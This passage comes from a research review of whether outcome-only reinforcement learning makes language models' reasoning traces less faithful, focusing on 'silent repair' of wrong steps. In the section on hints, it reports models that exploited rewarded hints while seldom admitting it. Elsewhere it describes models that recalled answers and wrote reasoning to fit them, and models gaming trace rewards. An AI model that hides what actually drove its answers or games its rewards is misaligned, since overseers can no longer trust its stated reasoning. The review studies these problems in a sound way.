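But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of outcome-only training. The Claude pair is one model in two modes, R1's training included much more than a reward for right answers, and QwQ and Qwen 72B differ in size. It's also unclear how much of the long thinking the audit covered. It lists 1,411 steps for R1's 172 right answers, about eight each, compared with twelve for V3. That's few for a model known for long traces, so either each step covered a lot of text or much of the thinking was left out.

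The second judge, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 130 responses, compared with 34 that remained after manual review. Arcuschin and colleagues report that the two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps. Because nearly all steps are fine, two judges can agree this often and still disagree about most of the shortcuts. The size of the gap between thinking and non-thinking models is therefore less certain than its direction.

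False alarms were even more common when the researchers asked each model to judge its own answers. The six models flagged 186 responses in total, of which only 24 were confirmed shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking flagged a bad step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, which the researchers take as evidence that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But it also flagged 40 of its 56 other correct answers. Its judgements of single steps are better evidence of awareness, since it flagged 17 of 21 confirmed shortcut steps and only about 7% of the rest.

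In a small follow-up, the researchers generated two new attempts at each of the 13 problems where Claude without thinking had taken a confirmed shortcut. Of the 26 attempts, 17 contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. On these problems, an outcome-only reward would have favoured the attempts without shortcuts, as the theorem by Wen and colleagues predicts when sound traces succeed more often. However, the sample is tiny, and an attempt without an obvious shortcut isn't necessarily sound.

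### Flawed steps and problem difficulty

Human annotation avoids some of the problems with model judges. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. These are the expert-checked solutions on which Zhang and colleagues tested their judges. Among the solutions with a right final answer, the trace error rate was:

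| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 3.5% (7 of 200) |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% (94 of 500) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% (161 of 500) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% (259 of 500) |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they had people annotate correct answers from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

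These figures are far above the 0% to 2% from the search for silent repair, mainly because they cover more than silent repair. The annotators marked unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as well as miscalculations, so a solution to an olympiad problem that skips half the proof counts as flawed even if every number in it is right. They recorded where the first error was, but not whether the model later repaired it or whether it mattered.

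The expert annotators also found the work difficult. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Annotators had more trouble agreeing on flawed solutions than on sound ones, so flawed solutions are probably overrepresented among those discarded.

Models make more errors on harder problems, so a smaller share of their right answers comes from sound traces. This can produce the rise with difficulty even if models recover no more often on hard problems. Suppose sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time, whatever the difficulty. If 90% of a model's traces are sound, about 5% of its right answers come from unsound ones. If only 30% are sound, the figure is 51%. That difference covers almost the whole range in the table, although the recovery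 rate stays at 40%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that their results point to a limitation of rewarding only the final answer. On their hardest set, about half of the right answers had flawed traces, which such a reward would accept. They don't show how training on that reward affects the share of flawed traces.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar curve for models solving synthetic school problems, which need a set number of operations and have steps that can be verified exactly. The share of right answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Few of these were coincidences. Of about 750 such traces at 23 operations, only 20 had a wrong value that reached the answer and happened to match.

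### Long traces from reasoning models

The models in most of these audits write a handful of steps. Reasoning models can write hundreds, including abandoned attempts and checks, which makes it much harder to say what counts as an error in the solution. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *ReasoningFlow* by turning each trace into a graph that links every step to the earlier steps it uses. They did this for QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, and had a Gemini model judge the steps on AIME competition problems and graduate-level science questions.

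Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The remaining 6.0%, which Lee and colleagues call "neglected" errors, fed into a right answer.

Silent repairs would mostly be among the neglected errors, but so would harmless slips and lucky coincidences. The 6.0% is also a share of wrong steps, and it can't be converted into a share of traces with such errors because one trace can contain many wrong steps. QwQ averaged 456 steps on an AIME problem. The links between steps are uncertain too, since the model that identified them scored 0.65 out of 1 against human annotation. If it misses a single link, a neglected error can be miscounted as unused.

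The same graphs show that reasoning models often check their work openly. A model adding up the mass of a chemical group wrote 16 + 13 = 31, then "Wait", and replaced it with 16 + 29 = 45. Models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace, three times as often as they checked the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrected ones as right, so many corrections replaced a step that was already right. This frequent open checking is consistent with the lower shortcut rates of thinking models, but it doesn't show how many errors the checks missed.

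*Reasoning Jury* (2026) had several models vote on defects in traces by nemotron-3-super, which solved 80% of the 2026 AIME problems. Traces with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal. Traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. An average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the traces with right answers had a fatal defect. Some of those defects may be silent repairs, and others may be mistakes by the jury.

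*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted the flaws by their role in the solution. Of 237 traces, 24 had a right answer and a reasoning error. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were numerical slips that didn't affect the conclusion. In two traces, the argument for the answer failed and the model reached the right answer by luck. The other eight errors were in exploratory passages or were explicitly repaired. Any silent repairs are most likely in this last group, since a model can drop an exploratory error without calling it wrong. The annotators in the pilot study had also disagreed most about this group.

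None of these audits reports the share of right answers from RL-trained models that contain a silently repaired error. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent repair only in non-thinking models. Lee and colleagues examined reasoning models but didn't separate silent repairs from other neglected errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) includes section-by-section human annotation of long traces, but the researchers selected traces likely to contain errors, so the annotation can't provide a base rate.

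In a usable audit, people would read long traces on new problems and check whether each error would have changed the answer. The audit would need many traces. If the true rate is 1%, reading 1,000 traces with right answers would turn up about ten silent repairs, and the 95% confidence interval would still run from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

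## Traces before and after outcome-only training

Several groups have compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They reached different conclusions about whether outcome-only training improves traces, mainly because they measured different properties on different tasks.

### Counting only sound solutions

Pass@K, a common measure of mathematical ability, is the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. RLVR usually raises the score for a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base model often matches or beats the trained one. In 2025, Yue and colleagues inferred that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

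Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were right answers with bad reasoning. They defined a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the trace and the answer are right. If D of G attempts succeed in this sense, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the K attempts drawn from the G succeeds. Pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of D. If four of eight attempts reach the right answer but only one of those four has a sound trace, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

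They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with a variant of GRPO. Under Pass@K, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems were published after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on the easier sets, MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model was no better.

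One of the base model's solutions from AIME 2024 has an odd flaw. Each corner of an octagon is red or blue with equal probability, and the task is to find the chance that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. The model counted the colourings that work, sorted by the number of blue corners:

| Blue corners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
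| Model's count | 1 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 115 |
| Correct count | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 22 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the answer is right. The model gave no derivation for the 24 cases it subtracted to get 46. It may have memorized the answer and chosen a last count to fit, which would be a kind of silent repair, or the errors may have cancelled by luck. The solution should fail CoT-Pass@K either way.

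### The trace error rate during training

CoT-Pass@K can rise simply because a model gets more answers right. The share of right answers that have a sound trace, which is one minus the trace error rate, is a better guide to trace quality. Wen and colleagues tracked this share by repeating the DAPO training. Their run took more than two weeks and reached an accuracy of about 44%, below the 50% or more that DAPO's developers had reported.

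The sound share rose slowly from the first steps of training onward, both on easy problems, which the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, and on hard ones, which it had never solved. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the hard problems, accuracy rose faster than the sound share. The base model had almost no right answers on those problems, so right answers with flawed reasoning must have become more frequent during training.

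These results depend on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a judge model with 8 billion parameters. For the CoT-Pass@K comparison, it assessed each trace three times, and the researchers reported results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. They argue that requiring three passes makes wrongful acceptance very rare. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed traces and its mistakes are independent, only 0.0125% of flawed traces pass all three times. But the judge may well miss the same error each time, in which case the figure would stay near 5%.

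When a model makes many attempts, even a low rate of judging errors matters. If 40 flawed solutions reach the right answer and the judge has a 5% chance of accepting each, there is an 87% chance that it accepts at least one. Such errors probably help the base model more, because it has more flawed solutions, so they don't explain the trained model's lead. A bias against brief solutions might explain it, since the judge had instructions to look for missing steps and models often write longer solutions after RLVR. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fuller explanations instead of fewer errors. The researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand and considered the judge fairly reliable.

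In a smaller comparison, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K for *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They had GPT-4o translate each solution into formal logic and flag false premises, invalid rules, miscalculations and formatting errors. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions had no flagged errors, compared with 0% for the base model. The base model's 0% follows from the definition, since a solution counted as error-free only if its answer was right.

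The remaining 15% is more informative. On problems that both models solved, as few as 4% of the trained model's solutions had a flagged error. Flaws were therefore more common on newly solved problems, which fits Ding and colleagues' view that flawed traces are stepping stones. However, GPT-4o classified only 57.8% of the human-labelled test solutions correctly. Half of the test solutions had no errors, so answering "no error" every time would have scored 50%.

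The error categories also don't record whether the model recovered. One sample problem in GPT-4o's instructions mentions "8 more solar systems for every planet" and 20 planets. The sample response says each planet has 8 solar systems, then multiplies 20 by 9 without comment and gets a total of 200 planets and solar systems. If the odd wording means nine systems per planet, that total is right and the response silently repairs its own premise. The instructions label the response only as having a false premise.

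### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A sound trace may still have no effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues turned their test of cutting the trace short into a score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). With p<sub>k</sub> for the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p<sub>T</sub> for the probability after the full trace of T tokens, the measure is

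$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer and any other answer. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the answer 18 dollars before it writes any steps, and that probability never changes, CIR is zero. If the probability stays low until the final calculation, CIR is high.

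Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns what an outside reader could do with the trace. They deleted the model's answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini follow the steps to an answer, once with the question and once without:

$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the two answers agree}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Neither measure detects silent repair. Given the faulty trace about Janet's eggs, GPT-4o-mini should answer 20 dollars whether or not it sees the question, which gives an SR of 1 even though the model's answer is 18. CIR can also be high for a trace with a repaired error, as long as the model's answer depends on the other steps.

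The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Tasks that started with low scores usually ended with them, especially for SR. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out the slopes and line equations it needed. On matrix puzzles, its accuracy improved but the trace shrank to a vague plan. The most extreme trace came from Llama-3.2-3B on a number puzzle called futoshiki, where by the end of training it consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's template.

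To test whether the traces had helped the model learn, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. So on many of the tasks where both measures were low, the model could learn to solve the puzzle without a trace, and the reward did not encourage useful traces.

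Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, the same model's CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy there rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, so 50 points isn't a fixed threshold. The measures probably rise when the model can't easily reach the answer without writing out the steps. This would also explain why Wen and colleagues saw traces improve on competition problems.

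A trace can also lose its role in producing the answer if the model already knows that answer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) compares a base model with versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) and after further reinforcement learning. When the reinforcement learning reused problems from earlier training, the model's activations began to represent the final answer well before it had done any meaningful computation. The researchers estimate that the model still worked out about half of these problems, but recalled the answers to the other half and wrote reasoning to fit.

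### Training the model to use its trace

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the traces more useful. For eight tasks where both measures had fallen close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before starting RLVR. The fine-tuning used only the steps, not the answers. The table gives approximate scores at the end of RLVR.

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
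|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

Other work suggests that accuracy can improve even when the worked solutions are wrong. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on GSM8K solutions with deliberate errors and then applied GRPO. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell as low as 13.8%, but GRPO brought it back to about 60%, the level it reached after fine-tuning on correct solutions. GRPO reached 69.3% when it started from eight incorrect three-line examples, which demonstrated little more than the format, and 35% without any examples.

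Misra and colleagues conclude that a model mainly learns how to lay out a solution from fine-tuning, and discovers the reasoning that works through reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, because a model that kept writing faulty steps but learned to answer correctly would score just as well.

The other remedy that Yu and colleagues tried needs no worked solutions. They added one of their measures to the reward:

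$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Here α and β are the weights of the added terms (β is not the recovery rate from the formal argument). Adding either term with a weight of 1 improved the traces without lowering accuracy, and rewarding one measure generally raised the other. A model could game the SR reward by restating the question in its trace, so the researchers also computed a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and it improved too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports similar success with training that makes information about the answer pass through the trace, on tasks including mathematics problems from DAPO's training set.

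These methods make traces more useful, but they don't directly discourage silent repair. A trace gets the SR reward if it leads a reader to one answer, even a wrong one. A CIR reward may help indirectly, because a model that relies more on its trace might carry the trace's errors through to its answer, where the outcome reward would penalise them.

### Models given a wrong argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) come closer to testing silent repair. They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking and compared the result with a run without it.

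A model passes their test on a problem if it meets two conditions. In both runs, its reasoning and answer must support the same position, or the text must explicitly identify the flaw that made it change position. The inserted argument must also change the position the model reaches in its reasoning or its answer. For two model families with public versions from different stages of training, the pass rates were:

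| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the pass rate by 10 to 14 points. It made almost no difference when applied directly to the MiMo base model, so rewarding answers doesn't always lower the pass rate. Han and colleagues scored only problems where the inserted argument opposed the model's original position. This left 42% of them for the Olmo base model but 70% or more for the later versions, so the comparison with the base model is less reliable than the one between the last two stages.

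Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards that score the format and the answer but not whether the reasoning is coherent. They use "silent corrections" to mean right answers that don't follow from the stated reasoning. But their test counts some acknowledged corrections as failures too. If a model identifies the flaw in the inserted argument and returns to its original answer, it fails the second condition because the argument has changed neither its position nor its answer. Some of the drop could therefore come from models getting better at openly rejecting bad arguments.

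Across the twelve models in the main comparison, most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion rather than from the argument having no effect, so unexplained changes of position are the more likely cause of the drop. But the main results don't break failures down this way by training stage, so it's unclear from them whether silent corrections became more common.

### Admitting to a hint

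In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The researchers expected outcome-based training on harder problems to raise these rates, because a model that needs its trace would be more likely to write down what it relies on. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming tasks. Mentions of hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. If the 63% gain was on MMLU and the 41% gain on GPQA, and both were measured from the start of training to the plateau, the model began at about 17% and 14%.

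Outcome-based training therefore didn't make this model less likely to mention the hints it used, but its traces still left most uses of a hint unmentioned. Anthropic notes that the questions may have been easy enough to answer without a trace, and that it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasoning on tasks that require a trace.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In one printed trace, the reasoning supports the correct option and then switches to the rewarded one without explanation. Silent repair is usually the reverse, a change from a wrong step to a right answer, but here too the reward depended only on the answer, and the model didn't learn to explain the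 change.

Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results on hints, the plateau is only indirect evidence about acknowledged corrections.

### Why the results can all be true

A trace's soundness, its influence on the answer and how fully it shows what the model did can change separately. A model that learns to solve a puzzle directly no longer depends on its trace, even if every step it writes is correct. On a long calculation, it may depend on nearly every step and still correct an error without mentioning it. The tasks also explain much of the difference between the findings of Wen and colleagues and those of Yu and colleagues, since both found improvement on difficult mathematics.

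None of these comparisons counts silent repairs before and after training. The closest measure is the trace error rate, the share of right answers with flawed traces, but it can fall while silent repairs increase. Suppose training raises accuracy from 20% to 80% and lowers the trace error rate from 40% to 20%. Right answers with flawed traces still rise from 8% of all attempts to 16%. If silent repairs make up a quarter of these before training and half afterwards, they rise from 2% of all attempts to 8%.

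### The same behaviour without a reward

Models can also learn to ignore a wrong step without any reinforcement learning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in short arithmetic chains. A clean chain looks like this:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

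The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers corrupted some of the chains by replacing a number in the problem or in the middle step with a random one, but kept the final answer. A corrupted chain might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96, although 50 − 19 is 31. This training example is a silent repair because a wrong step leads to the right answer and nothing marks the error.

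In one experiment, 1% of the problems and 10% of the middle steps had a corrupted number. The model first learned to calculate its answer from the middle step, which gives 31 in this example. Later in training, when the problem and the step didn't match, it spread its probability over all the possible numbers. Eventually it stopped using the step and calculated the answer from the problem, which gives 96. This strategy is better for predicting the next token because the problem was reliable 99% of the time and the step only about 90%.

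With less noise in the steps, the model kept using them throughout training. It did so even when the data contained no errors and calculating directly from the problem would have predicted the answers equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simpler rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the problem takes two. When they lengthened the problem so that skipping the step took three operations, the model began to ignore the step only at a higher noise level. Jia and Mu's language models likewise followed inserted errors more often on harder tasks.

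Wang and colleagues also measured how often the model reached the right answer after writing a wrong step. This corresponds to the recovery rate β in the formal argument, except that it concerns a middle step instead of a whole trace. The measured rate stayed close to zero until the noise in the steps passed a threshold, then rose sharply. All these recoveries were silent because the model could write only numbers and a few symbols, so it had no way to write that a step was wrong.

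The experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can produce silent recovery if the data contains enough wrong steps followed by right answers. It doesn't show how common such examples are in large language models' pre-training text, and its chains have only one middle step, so they can't include much of the checking and backtracking found in long traces. If large models do learn silent recovery in pre-training, RLVR doesn't have to create it, but could still make it more or less common. Wang and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to their models and leave that to future work.

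## Outcome and process supervision compared in training

To learn whether a different reward would have produced better traces, researchers have to train the same starting model in different ways, because comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can't show this. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of this kind on problems written in ordinary language, reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

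### The first comparison

The DeepMind researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. For outcome supervision, they used a method they call final-answer RL. They showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and fine-tuned it on every solution with a right answer. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best model. Unlike GRPO, this method only trains the model to imitate solutions with right answers and never penalizes those with wrong ones.

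For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which show the steps as well as the answer. They also trained two kinds of reward model to score solutions step by step. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned from people's judgements of the steps in 1,560 solutions.

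At test time, each trained model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Two people then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model for wrong steps. The range in the table runs from the share of solutions in which both people found a wrong step to the share in which at least one did.

| Training | Solution picked by | Trace error rate | Range | Wrong answers |
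|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% | 20.2% |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% | 14.8% |
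| Human solutions, then final-answer RL | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% | 14.2% |
| Five examples, then RL on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then RL on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then RL on process-model scores | Process reward model | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% | 12.9% |

The top two rows show the main result. Training on answers alone gave nearly the same accuracy as training on human solutions, but its correct answers contained wrong steps much more often. When an outcome reward model picked the solution, 12.4% of correct answers had wrong steps after training on answers alone, compared with 4.4% after training on human solutions.

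These pairs don't show that final-answer RL made the traces worse, because the two models also had different starting points. One had seen thousands of human solutions and the other only five examples. Uesato and colleagues report no trace error rate for the five-example model before RL, so the 19.8% after RL could be a rise or a fall. They mention that its early samples had many trace errors, which makes a fall more plausible.

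The only direct before-and-after comparison uses the model that learned from human solutions and then had final-answer RL. Its trace error rate rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference of one or two solutions in 200 that is not statistically significant. When the outcome reward model selected the solutions, the rate fell from 4.4% to 3.7%. But the RL stage was mild. It used one right solution per problem and lowered the share of wrong answers by only about two percentage points, so stronger RL might have changed the traces more.

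The people checking the steps also disagreed a lot. In the top row, both checkers faulted only about a quarter of the solutions that at least one of them faulted. The ranges overlap for almost every pair of models, but they aren't confidence intervals. The model trained on human solutions does better at both ends, with 4.8% against 7.9% by the strict count and 18.0% against 31.7% by the lenient one, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

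Uesato and colleagues measured whether the reasoning steps were sound, which is broader than silent repair. In the flawed trace they print, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get 12 masks in two days. The quoted statement is nonsense, but every number is right, so there was no wrong value to repair.

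Sounder traces may also make wrong answers easier to catch. When 30% of questions were left unanswered based on a reward model's score, the error rate on the rest fell fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and threefold for the one with five examples and final-answer RL. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the reward model's confidence estimates are better when it can rely on the steps, but they say this needs more study.

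### Judges that learn to check steps from answers alone

The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, but using it to select solutions cut the trace error rate from 11.4% to 4.4%. That rate counts only solutions with correct final answers, so the reward model must have been responding to more than the answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's.

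Part of the gap between 85% and 77% follows from how the labels work. If a solution has four correct steps followed by a slip and a wrong answer, people label the first four steps as correct, but the outcome labels mark them all as incorrect because the final answer is wrong. A reward model given only those four steps can't predict the slip. If it predicts success, its prediction matches the human labels but not the outcome labels it was trained on. The lower trace error rate is therefore better evidence than this gap that the model had learned to check steps.

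The outcome reward model also worked as a training signal. Replacing final-answer RL with RL on its scores lowered the five-example model's trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. Both methods use only answers as labels, but the reward model's scores also depend on the steps before the answer, which final-answer RL ignores.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in judges that write out their reasoning. Each judge reads someone else's solution, reasons about it, labels each step as right or wrong, and finally says whether the answer is right. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, yet after training on 3,200 solutions the judges were much better at finding the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions into one score, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 63.8 to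 77.7 and its thinking version from 60.3 to 85.2.

The written reasoning was essential. When the instruct model had to give its labels without reasoning first, its score rose by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much the reasoning has to reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Z is the judge's written reasoning, Y is the correctness of the steps, D is the outcome (whether the answer is right), and R is what the judge has computed before it starts writing. The left side is the information the reasoning gives about the correctness of the steps. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge writes its reasoning. The second term grows with the judge's error rate P<sub>e</sub> while that rate is below one half. The third is how uncertain the outcome remains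 once the correctness of every step is known.

Silent repair increases the third term because it lets solutions with wrong steps reach right answers. Suppose half of the solutions are sound and all of these reach the right answer. Suppose also that the judge always determines correctly whether the final answer is right, based only on its written reasoning. If 5% of the flawed solutions also reach the right answer, the judge's reasoning must carry at least 0.86 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a solution is flawed. If 40% do, the minimum drops to 0.40 bits. Outcome rewards therefore teach a judge to check steps most reliably when flawed traces with right answers are rare, which is when a judge that checks steps is least needed.

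Uesato and colleagues similarly warned in 2022 that outcome training might approximate step labels only in domains such as mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. Fan and colleagues' results with AI agents fit this. Agents can fail without any single step being clearly wrong, and the judges' average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on agent tasks.

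The improvement isn't guaranteed in mathematics either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging answers, but its ProcessBench score peaked early in training and then declined. Fan and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. The judge writes the step labels itself but isn't rewarded for them, so this is a small example of outcome-only training first improving and then degrading unrewarded text. The experiment measures how well judges find errors and doesn't cover the traces of models solving problems, which need a separate test.

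### Six kinds of flawed-but-correct solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the errors in solutions that reach the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, then collected four responses to each of 170 competition and textbook-style problems. They used a model to draft a list of error types, which four people with training in advanced mathematics revised and used to sort the flawed solutions with right answers.

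| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After confused steps, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes the triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
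| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Most of these aren't silent repairs, since a missing check or an unproved generalisation contains no wrong value. The closest match is the Miracle Step. One example in the judge model's instructions is a silent repair, in which a solution derives x = −827 from a wrong equation and then uses the correct x = 73 in the next step. Other Miracle Steps are jumps with nothing to repair. In one, the trained model tried two pairs of functions in an equation, neither of which worked, and then gave the correct pair without deriving it.

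Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answer without its reasoning steps. They had it answer without writing a trace and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flaw. They think memorised answers probably contribute to Miracle Steps, because the problems were too hard for the model to solve reliably and had too many possible answers for blind guessing.

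The comparison fits the idea that a model can give the correct answer from memory even when its derivation fails, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a correlation. An answer's presence among 64 candidates is also weak evidence of memorization. One of their lists for a problem with the answer 468 also includes 312, 208, 325 and 1040, which could equally come from a partial calculation inside the model.

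They then gave 32 problems to four leading models of 2025 and had people check the solutions that reached the right answer. Of these, 4 of 29 were flawed for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers selected problems on which their own small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They also note that o4-mini gave very brief solutions, which made it hard to tell whether a step was missing from its reasoning or just not written down.

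### Rewarding the solution with a rubric

To replace the outcome reward, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes target the six kinds of flaw, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps, and are meant to accept any valid method. Gemini then marked sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict those marks. Its predictions served as the reward during reinforcement learning.

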